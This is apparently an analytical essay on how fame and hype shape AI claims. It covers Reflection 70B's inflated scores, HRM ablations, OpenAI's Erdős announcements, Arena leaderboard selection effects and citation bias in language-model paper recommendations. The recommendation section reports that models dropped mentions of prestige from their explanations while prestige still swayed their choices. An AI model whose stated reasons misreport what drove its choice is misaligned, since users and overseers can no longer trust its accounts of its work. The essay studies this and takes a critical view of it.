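| HumanEval | Programming | 91.0% | 89.0% |
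| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.1% | 87.6% |

Chaudhary had found a bug in the scoring code that inflated the results on some tests, including the two in mathematics. The bug does not explain why his MMLU score went up when Artificial Analysis had found a much lower one. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports that users also suspected the online version had been passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary denied it, although he could reproduce some of the strange answers behind the suspicion. Critics replied that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved the same way. The published evidence fits either a careless or a dishonest launch.

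The correction spread quickly through the same channels as the claim. VentureBeat put a warning at the top of its launch story after four days, and The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reported Shumer's admission that the model had not achieved the original scores. People choosing a model that autumn may well have heard about it.

Shumer could still reach a large audience. In February 2026 he published an essay on X about how fast AI was advancing, and many of its readers had presumably never heard of Reflection 70B. Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype". Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could now do complex work at record speed but thought the essay was irresponsible.

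### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had a better claim to its score than Reflection did, but its inventors and many of its admirers seem to have been wrong about what produced that score. Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the model in June 2025. HRM has only 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, whereas Reflection had 70 billion. Its design, which Sapient said was inspired by the brain, pairs a slow "planner" module with a fast "worker" module. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

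ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that posts on X about the model had more than 4 million views and YouTube videos about it had more than 475,000. ARC Prize tested HRM on 100 puzzles that are not available online, and it scored 32%, nine points lower than on the public puzzles. Some difference was to be expected, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty and chance alone can move a score on 100 puzzles by several points. ARC Prize considered this drop to be at the high end of normal. If HRM had merely been fitted to the public puzzles, its score could have fallen to 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

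ARC Prize then ran ablation tests, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system at a time to see how much each contributes. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's planner and worker with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five percentage points of HRM's. Even that gap may not be due to the design, because HRM used more computation than the transformer.

The number of times the model revised its answer mattered much more. HRM produces an answer, feeds it back into itself and determines whether to continue. Allowing one revision instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Training the model with revisions helped more than allowing extra revisions during the test. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first attempt than a model trained with one.

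Sapient had trained HRM on 960 puzzles, including the example grids (but not the answers) from the 400 on which it would be tested. ARC Prize trained a version on only the example grids from those 400, and it still scored 31%. Most of HRM's performance therefore came from learning the test puzzles. That is a legitimate way to solve them, but it makes the model less general than its name suggests. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code, so it cannot attempt a new one without more training.

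The original announcement mostly credited the brain-inspired design, and the paper said comparatively little about the revision loop. The ablation results corrected this, but they probably reached fewer people, because "a small brain-like model reasons well" is easier to share than "an ordinary transformer does nearly as well in the same training set-up".

Specialists did adopt the part that worked. In the 2025 competition, ARC Prize awarded first place for papers to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model. The model keeps the repeated revision but uses a single network with about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

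### Two announcements about Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website tracks the many unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025, OpenAI staff posted about using GPT-5 on the list. Mark Sellke wrote that it had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then restated this as the much stronger claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

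Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and that the OpenAI staff deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

The correction may have reached more people than the claim. Bloom was an obvious authority, he answered in public, and well-known rivals of OpenAI repeated the point. Within days the correction reached the business press in Olson's (2025) Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. But the column wrongly said that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own work. In Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, and OpenAI's staff made them sound like discoveries. Finding them was useful,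 because relevant papers are often scattered across fields that use different terms, but that received less attention than the claim or the correction.

Seven months later OpenAI made another announcement about an Erdős problem, and this time the result was new. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. More carefully scaled grids give somewhat more, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do substantially better. As Computational Complexity (2026) explains, OpenAI proved that there is a fixed number ε above zero, and an endless series of ever larger arrangements, with at least

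n^(1 + ε)

pairs at unit distance. For large enough n, this is more than any of the grids can achieve, so the conjecture is false.

Lijie Chen, a researcher at OpenAI, ran the internal model that found the proof, and Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it. OpenAI then had nine outside mathematicians verify it before the announcement in May 2026. The nine mathematicians also wrote a companion paper explaining the argument.

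Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. One of them, Fields Medalist Tim Gowers, called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. OpenAI chose the experts whose praise it published, but the proof was public, so other mathematicians could check it independently.

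Early access also improved the news coverage. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* could include reservations from people who had studied the proof. Several noted that a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer, and that the model had applied known tools in a new place. In October, reporters had to wait for Bloom to see the posts. OpenAI was equally famous both times, so the difference in how well its claims held up came from the work and the checking.

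Reflection, HRM and the October posts are not a fair sample of announcements, because they are well known partly for the problems outsiders found in them. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the GPQA scores that laboratories reported with results from its own tests of the same models. xAI reported 87.5% for Grok 4, and Epoch measured 87.0%. Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch measured 67.0%. One of Mistral's models did better in Epoch's test than in the company's. For these and four other models, the difference was never more than one standard error, which is well within the range of chance. Large companies' scores on this test seem broadly accurate.

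### Money before results

Some founders can raise large sums before they have a model or a score to announce. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion, without having released a product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It raised about $2 billion in July at a valuation of $12 billion and released its first product in October. Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. It raised just over $1 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money.

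HyperWrite, by comparison, raised $2.8 million in March 2023 and had two million users by that November. The companies are not closely comparable, because training a large model from scratch costs far more than building a writing assistant. Still, investors evidently had reasons other than user numbers for giving Sutskever, Murati and LeCun a billion dollars or more.

Investors had good reasons besides fame to back the three founders, who had all led major research teams and could persuade other skilled people to join them. A fairer test of the effect of fame alone would compare them with equally able researchers whom investors had not heard of, but such researchers are hard to identify.

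### How picking the best score inflates it

People who cannot judge a model for themselves often look at its rank. The most influential ranking is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents, using a method called the Bradley-Terry model. It reports the results on the scale that chess players know as Elo, where model A beats model B with probability

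1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

if A's score is d points higher. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52.4%.

The top models have similar scores. In March 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues) reported that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. By the formula above, that is a lead of about 56 points, or three points per place. Arena estimates scores from a limited number of votes, so luck can easily move a model several places.

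A company that can test several versions of a model and publish only one can make use of that luck. Suppose every version has a true score of 1200, and each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A company that tests one version will get 1200 on average. A company that tests two and publishes the better score gets 1190 only if both come out low, which has a probability of one-quarter. Its average is therefore

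¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205

With five versions, the probability that all of them score low is 1/32, and the average published score is 1209.4, even though no version is better than the others.

Real errors can take many values. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly the precision that a thousand votes provide, the best of ten scores is on average 15 points too high and the best of 27 is 20 points too high. If places near the top are three points apart, an extra 20 points would move a model up six or seven places.

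The versions a company tests usually also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score tends to be a better model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters. Its published lead reflects both quality and luck.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that large companies had been doing this kind of testing extensively. They analysed 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the idea for the study came from their experience submitting models to it.

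*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google on Arena's main leaderboard from January to March 2025. Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Academic laboratories had none. The paper's later conference version says that a provider with 27 private versions then made one model public, and it ranked second.

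The model Meta had entered also differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version and changed its policies.

Singh and colleagues tested how much chance could affect rankings by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each direction, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is not surprising. But a company allowed to publish only the higher of the identical copies' scores would still have ranked above the four models between them.

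Testing also shows companies what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they prefer, and companies whose models appear more often collect more of this data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. By their estimate, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the votes. The highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

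They then trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data to measure how useful this information was. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests similar to Arena's, when none of its training data came from Arena, and 49.9% when 70% did. The Arena data did little to improve its results on other kinds of task, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to suit this style of test.

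### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of that criticism. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It said large companies tested more because they developed more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

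LMArena had the better argument about the size of the inflation. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to suggest that private testing could add a great deal to a score, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, which is plausible because the bell-curve calculation gives about 14 points in that case. A gain of 11 points is much less than 100 but still enough to move a model up several places near the top.

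LMArena also said that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. If a lucky version scores 1220 on its first 1,000 votes and then gets its true score of 1200 on the next 1,000, its combined score is about 1210, and further votes bring it closer to 1200. However, a model gets the most attention from journalists and investors in its first days, before many of those votes have been cast.

The dispute over open models is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share of open models was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

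Finally, LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 requests, so the doubled win rate does not show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues defend the use of ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's. But a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training for one test brings an equal gain on the other. Access to the data probably gives an advantage, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

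### What Arena changed

LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that it introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025. Any model that a company has tested anonymously before release carries the tag until it has collected enough new votes. The tag deals with luck in the first score, as long as people who quote the rank also mention it.

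Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026, Arena now also keeps a public list of models it has retired. This change came after Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models they studied, while officially listing 47 as retired. A company that makes a model available on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on Arena.

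Arena did not adopt the main recommendations, which were to publish every score and to limit private versions to about three at a time. Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they do not want. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with them. These companies therefore keep their information advantage, which is greatest for those that can afford to build many versions.

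Hays and colleagues showed that a company can gain an advantage even without secrecy. If it openly enters two near-identical models, each gets its own votes and therefore its own chance of a lucky score, which they call the "lottery ticket" effect. They propose making companies rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. For example, if a company ranks copy A above copy B but the votes give A 1190 and B 1210, both get 1190, so the second copy brings no benefit.

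*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even impartially run leaderboards can be manipulated if they rely on the Bradley-Terry model.

Leaderboards with fixed questions have a similar weakness. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on standard tests. The higher-ranked model's lead was statistically significant in only three pairs, even assuming that nobody had tested versions in private. The order within the other 391 pairs could easily be due to chance.

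On such a leaderboard, each extra version tested privately adds less chance of a lucky score than an independent attempt would, because every version answers the same questions and versions of one model tend to get the same ones wrong. Yang and Chen calculated that 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar they are. On Arena, even identical copies collect separate votes, so their scores can differ by chance.

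### Fake stars on GitHub

Users of GitHub, the website where most programmers share code, can give a project a star. Many people treat the number of stars as a sign that a project is worth trying, but anyone can buy stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2025), He, Yang and colleagues searched the site's public activity records from 2019 to 2024 for stars that somebody had probably paid for.

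Their software, StarScout, looks for accounts that do almost nothing except star a project or two, and for groups of accounts that star the same projects within the same short period, which independent users are unlikely to do. Neither pattern proves that the stars were bought, so the researchers call them "suspected". They found that the practice grew rapidly in 2024. Most of the suspected stars went to short-lived projects that spread malicious software, but AI projects were among the main recipients of the rest.

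The researchers then tracked how many genuine stars the projects gained. Fake stars were associated with more genuine ones for less than two months, and with fewer after that. In the follow-up to Music Lab, false popularity lasted longer and became real for most songs. The effect may fade for software because programmers who install a project soon find out whether it works. A simpler explanation, which the study cannot rule out, is that people with weak projects are more likely to buy stars, and those projects would have lost users anyway.

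## How language models choose which papers to recommend

Researchers increasingly use language models to find papers and draft reference lists. A model produces titles from what it learned in training unless it has a search tool, which gives it a list of candidate papers to choose from, often with their authors, venues and citation counts. Both methods can favour well-known work. Famous papers appear more often in training data, which makes them easier for a model to recall, and a prestigious venue or high citation count can sway its choice from a list.

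### References from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, studied which references GPT-4 suggests for 166 machine learning papers from four leading AI conferences. They gave it each paper's authors, abstract and introduction, with anonymous markers in place of the citations, and asked it to suggest a reference for each marker. The papers had appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their reference lists.

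About 64% of the references GPT-4 suggested were real, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the references the authors had chosen. GPT-4 invented more references where the authors had cited obscure papers, so looking only at real suggestions could exaggerate the gap. But when Algaba and colleagues compared each real suggestion with the reference the authors had cited at the same place in the text, the gap was still 1,257. It also remained after they accounted for the papers' age, venue, title length and number of authors.

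The same group ran a larger test in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), asking GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 journal articles from many fields. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real publication. More than 60% of these matches were among the most cited 1% for their field and year, over twice the share among the articles' own references.

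They also made a stricter comparison: if an article cited 30 works and GPT-4o named 12 real ones, for example, they compared those 12 with the 12 most cited of the 30. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. The suggestions were about as close to the article's topic as its own references were, so the model was not just listing famous papers regardless of subject.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found that the bias depends on why an author cites a paper. They hid citing sentences in 1,746 language-technology papers and asked six models, including GPT-5.1, to write replacements and name real papers to cite. The papers the models named had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the original authors' choices, and the gap was widest when the sentence used the cited work as support. When the sentence criticised a paper or presented it as a rival, the gap was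 much smaller, and two models chose papers with fewer citations than the authors' choices. However, the models' choices for these sentences were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the authors', probably because authors compare their work with recent competitors.

More capable models may not remove the bias. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, reported that larger versions of the model came closer to the real distribution of citations. But Algaba and colleagues found a similar bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were more capable than GPT-4.

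Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references generated by ten models across four fields. The references that actually existed had median citation counts of roughly 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in those fields generally. This comparison exaggerates the models' bias toward highly cited papers, because the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, which naturally have many citations.

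The differences between models are more informative, since all ten received the same prompts. GPT-5-mini invented 11% of its references, compared with 45% for the older GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini's real references had a higher median citation count (1,036 against 743). Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 invented more references than Haiku 3.5 did, and its real references were less cited. In both pairs, the model that invented more references had less cited real ones. We would expect the opposite if models seemed biased only because they garbled the titles of obscure papers, which were then counted as invented.

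Naser also found that a reference usually exists if several models suggest it. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model suggested matched a real publication, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models suggested. Keeping only titles that several models suggest would remove most invented titles, but it would probably also remove real papers too obscure for more than one model to recall.

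### Personal ties, gender and country

Models seem less biased than people in some respects. Liu and colleagues used a network of 2.1 million researchers linked by joint papers to measure how closely authors were connected to the people they cited. Where they could trace a connection, authors cited themselves or a direct co-author 7% to 10% of the time, while the models suggested papers by those people at most 1.6% of the time. However, the prompt did not name the authors, so the models could hardly have favoured people connected to them. Algaba and colleagues did name the authors in their larger study, and GPT-4o still suggested fewer self-citations than the authors had made. Fewer self-citations could help outsiders, although researchers often have good reason to cite their own earlier work when they are building on it.

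*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to name 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. The recommended scholars did not differ significantly in gender, race or country from the study's own list of leading scholars, though with lists this short, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. Most of the scholars in both groups were men, so the models reproduced an existing imbalance without visibly adding to it.

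Tian and colleagues found that the papers language models recommended had fewer citations on average than the papers on the researchers' own list of important work. This is little evidence that models recommend papers regardless of fame, because the researchers had chosen their list partly by citation count and discarded any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations.

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) isolated the effect of gender by replacing authors' names with invented male or female ones. Four models had to choose the most relevant works, usually ten, from a list of up to 48 that an article had cited. None showed a significant preference when the list had equal numbers of male and female names. In uneven lists, GPT-4o favoured men. In one comparison, it chose papers with male names when men were the minority about 9% more often than papers with female names when women were the minority.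 Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the list. The cause of GPT-4o's bias is unclear, because a simple preference for men should also have appeared in the even lists.

### Swapping papers' reputations

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) studied a wider set of signals. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics and gave the models ten candidate papers for each. Three were well known, three moderately known, two little known and two recent. The models received each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, along with its authors' names, affiliations and h-indices. They had to recommend one paper and briefly explain why.

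The titles, abstracts and order of the papers never changed. In the swapped lists, the venues, citation counts and author details of well-known and little-known papers were switched. In the boosted lists, less prominent papers were given more impressive details. An authority score combines all these signals on a scale from 0 to 1. One question was how to improve sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions in text, for product reviews with conflicting opinions. The details of three of its ten candidate papers changed as follows.

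| Paper | List | Venue | Citations | Highest author h-index | Authority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | NAACL, a leading conference | 767 | 167 | 0.91 |
| A | Swapped | Applied and Computational Engineering | 60 | 7 | 0.16 |
| B | Original | Applied and Computational Engineering | 60 | 7 | 0.16 |
| B | Swapped | NAACL | 767 | 167 | 0.91 |
| C | Original | EMNLP, a leading conference | 22 | 4 | 0.37 |
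| C | Boosted | EMNLP | 110 | 77 | 0.74 |

Suppose a model recommends paper A from the original list and paper B from the swapped one. Both lists describe the same research, so either the swapped details or chance must have changed its answer.

Jinadu and colleagues tested eight models with three sets of instructions and obtained 17,898 usable answers. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of swapped cases and 21.7% of boosted ones. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the models ran on their default settings, which can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers do not report how often the answer changed when they repeated an unaltered list. But the boosted lists had the same randomness, so chance probably explains no more than about 22 percentage points of the changes in swapped cases, which leaves at least 17 for the swap.

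Papers that lost their prestige in the swap also received a smaller share of recommendations. Well-known papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52% of recommendations from the original lists, but only 33% from the swapped lists. The share of recommendations going to little-known papers rose from 12% to 20%.

The evidence from boosting is weaker. When a boosted list changed the recommendation, the new choice had a higher authority score 68% of the time. But the models chose boosted papers only slightly more often than chance (27.1% against 25.6%), and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them less often than chance. The models may have chosen these papers less often than chance before boosting too, in which case boosting helped more than this comparison suggests.

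Swapping changed 22% of GPT-5.4's recommendations and 63% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The rate also varied by topic and was 16% for questions about attention mechanisms and 58% for text summarisation. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the same paper as one another more than 60% of the time, whereas random choices would agree 10% of the time. Researchers who use different companies' models may therefore still read the same papers.

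### How much each signal counts

Jinadu and colleagues calculated the authority score as

0.35 × venue + 0.29 × median h-index + 0.19 × highest h-index + 0.14 × citations + 0.03 × affiliation

where each signal runs from 0 to 1 within its topic. They derived these weights from a separate test of three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models chose among ten entries with the same title and abstract but different venues, citation counts and author details.

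The researchers used 15,000 observations to estimate how strongly each signal affected the chance of selection and how much of the variation in choices it explained. They averaged each signal's share of the total on these two measures to get its weight. Venue accounted for about 36% on the first measure and 35% on the second, giving it a weight of 0.35.

Authors' citation records mattered more than venue, although the study calls venue the dominant signal. The two h-index measures have a combined weight of 0.48, which is more than venue's. Affiliation had almost no effect once the models could see the other information about a paper. This is compatible with the finding that AI reviewers favour prestigious universities, because the experiments behind that finding changed only the affiliation.

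The weights show only the signals' relative importance. Together, the five signals explained little of the models' choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.033, where 0 means no explanatory power), even though the entries had identical text. Larger models may weigh the signals differently. The 39% figure does not depend on the weights, and the 68% figure hardly changes if all five signals are weighted equally.

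### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to judge papers on their content. The experiment tested a mild instruction to ignore authors' fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts, and a strong one to ignore venues as well and judge only the abstract. The table shows how often swapping changed the recommendation under each instruction. The figures for individual models in the last column are derived from their overall averages.

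| Model | Neutral | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 32% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49% | 43% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 65% | 51% |
| All eight | 44% | 42% | 31% |

The mild instruction seemed to backfire in the first three models, which Jinadu and colleagues class as frontier models. Together, these models made about 29 more changes in 750 cases, an increase that was statistically significant for the three combined but not for any one of them. The instruction did not mention venues, so the models may have relied on them more. It may also have made their answers more variable without increasing the influence of prestige. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller commercial model, did not show the effect.

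Instructions changed the models' explanations more than their choices. Under the neutral instruction, 31.6% of explanations mentioned citations, impact, famous authors or something similar. The strong instruction reduced this to 7.6%, a fall of about three-quarters, but reduced the share of changed recommendations by less than a third. A model can therefore stop mentioning prestige and still be influenced by it, so its explanations are a poor way to check for bias.

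The size of this gap is uncertain. Both instructions also told the models to base their explanations on technical merit or research content, which would reduce mentions of prestige no matter what drove the choice. Chance makes the fall in changed recommendations look smaller than it was. For example, if chance accounted for 15 of the 44 points under the neutral instruction, the strong instruction cut the rest from 29 points to 16, or by nearly half.

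The experiment by He also included an instruction telling GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet to treat all authors neutrally. The instruction reduced the gender bias only modestly, and in lists with mostly female names it strengthened the preference for those names.

A search tool could instead hide names, venues and citation counts from the model while it ranks papers. As with reviewers in double-blind review, the model may still recognise a famous paper from its title or abstract. The papers in the swapping experiment were real, so the models may have recognised some despite the false details. If so, models rely on reputation more overall than the experiment measured.

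### When prestige is a reasonable guide

Jinadu and colleagues count these changes as bias because the user asked for the paper that best addressed a question and the text of the papers stayed the same. They would not call the changes bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. But an abstract contains only what the authors say they found, and a paper whose results are wrong does not answer the question well. Acceptance at a selective conference means a few people have examined the full paper, and citations suggest others have found it useful, so someone choosing from ten abstracts can sensibly use both.

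The experiment also deliberately gave papers false details. In an ordinary search the details are usually true, and relying on them may lead to a better paper, so the 39% is not the share of bad recommendations.

Still, these signals are rough guides. Reviewers often disagree about the same paper, citations partly reflect earlier publicity, and a new paper has had no time to be cited. The three small models also gave the authors' h-indices more than three times the weight of the paper's own citations, which is hard to justify because an h-index mostly describes other work.

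Researchers could test whether prestige improves recommendations by asking experts to read all ten papers without the authors' names and choose the one that best answers the question. They could then check whether models' choices match the experts' more often when the models are given venues, citation counts and author details. Jinadu and colleagues did not collect expert judgements or show the swapped lists to people, who might have changed their choices as often as the models did.

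### From recommendations to citations

None of these studies tracked which recommended papers researchers read and cited. A specialist may already know the famous papers on a list and look only at the unfamiliar ones, while a newcomer may copy the whole list into a draft.

A model makes citations more unequal only if it leads researchers to cite famous papers more than they otherwise would. The studies in which models suggested references from memory indicate that this could happen, because the suggested papers were usually more cited than the ones the authors had chosen themselves. The evidence is weaker for tools that search first, since the swapping experiment did not compare their suggestions with people's choices. If researchers accept the suggestions, their papers will become training data for later models, which would recall the same famous papers even more easily.

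## Mechanistic interpretability: how a label came to mark a community

Interpretability researchers try to explain how an AI system arrives at its output, mostly by examining the numbers inside the system and changing some of them to see what happens.

A newcomer searching for work on the subject will probably type "mechanistic interpretability", a phrase that dates only from 2020. Older work on the same questions does not contain the phrase, so the newcomer may never see that work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the phrase spread and concludes that people now use it as much for a group of researchers as for a kind of research.

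### Where the term came from

In 2020 most interpretability work in machine learning studied image classifiers. Its main tool was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. A map might highlight a dog's ears, but it does not show how the network gets from ears to "dog". Researchers had also begun to doubt that such maps were reliable.

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to trace the steps between a network's input and its output. They studied neurons, units that each take in numbers from other units and put out one number, called an activation. They looked for circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that do a job together. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach new and important within computer vision.

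In 2021 several of these researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. They compared their aim to recovering a program's readable source code from the finished software. But language-processing researchers had been publishing analyses of what happens inside language models since at least 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at ACL's conferences. In 2020 ACL gave the subject its own conference track.

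The two groups seldom met. Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, and joined because they feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI. ACL's former restrictions on preprints also discouraged them from submitting to its conferences. Many language-processing researchers didn't know the other community existed, and the newcomers may have assumed that these researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

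### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The last column of the table applies each to an imaginary 2019 study in which language-processing researchers matched neurons to points of grammar without changing anything inside the model.

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | Does the 2019 study count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds cause and effect inside a model | No |
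| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's insides | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the community that grew up around the term | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI | Yes |

The two cultural meanings depend on who did the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the newer community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, and to the older one if they have close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. If a team from each community ran the same experiment, only the newer community's team would have done mechanistic work in the narrow cultural sense. The broad cultural sense arose when the older community adopted the label too, so it covers everyone in the field, whatever their methods. Jacob Andreas, a language-processing researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction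 of the authors' social network".

Neel Nanda, who wrote a popular guide to the field in 2022, said that mechanistic work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste rather than giving a strict technical definition. Since then the community has taken up methods related to saliency maps, which Olah had wanted to distinguish it from. Some researchers would instead reserve the word "mechanistic" for a complete causal path from a model's input to its output, which would exclude most of the early work that made the term famous.

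### Activation patching and probing

Activation patching is a way to find which part of a model carries a piece of information. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves the activations from the first sentence, then runs the second and overwrites the activations at one point with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that point probably carries information about the city.

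Two teams, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, first applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to edit facts stored in a language model, in a paper known as ROME. Nanda's guide then attributed the technique to ROME. It also classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME itself. A student who relied on the guide would have dated the technique two years late and credited the wrong people, even though both earlier papers were public.

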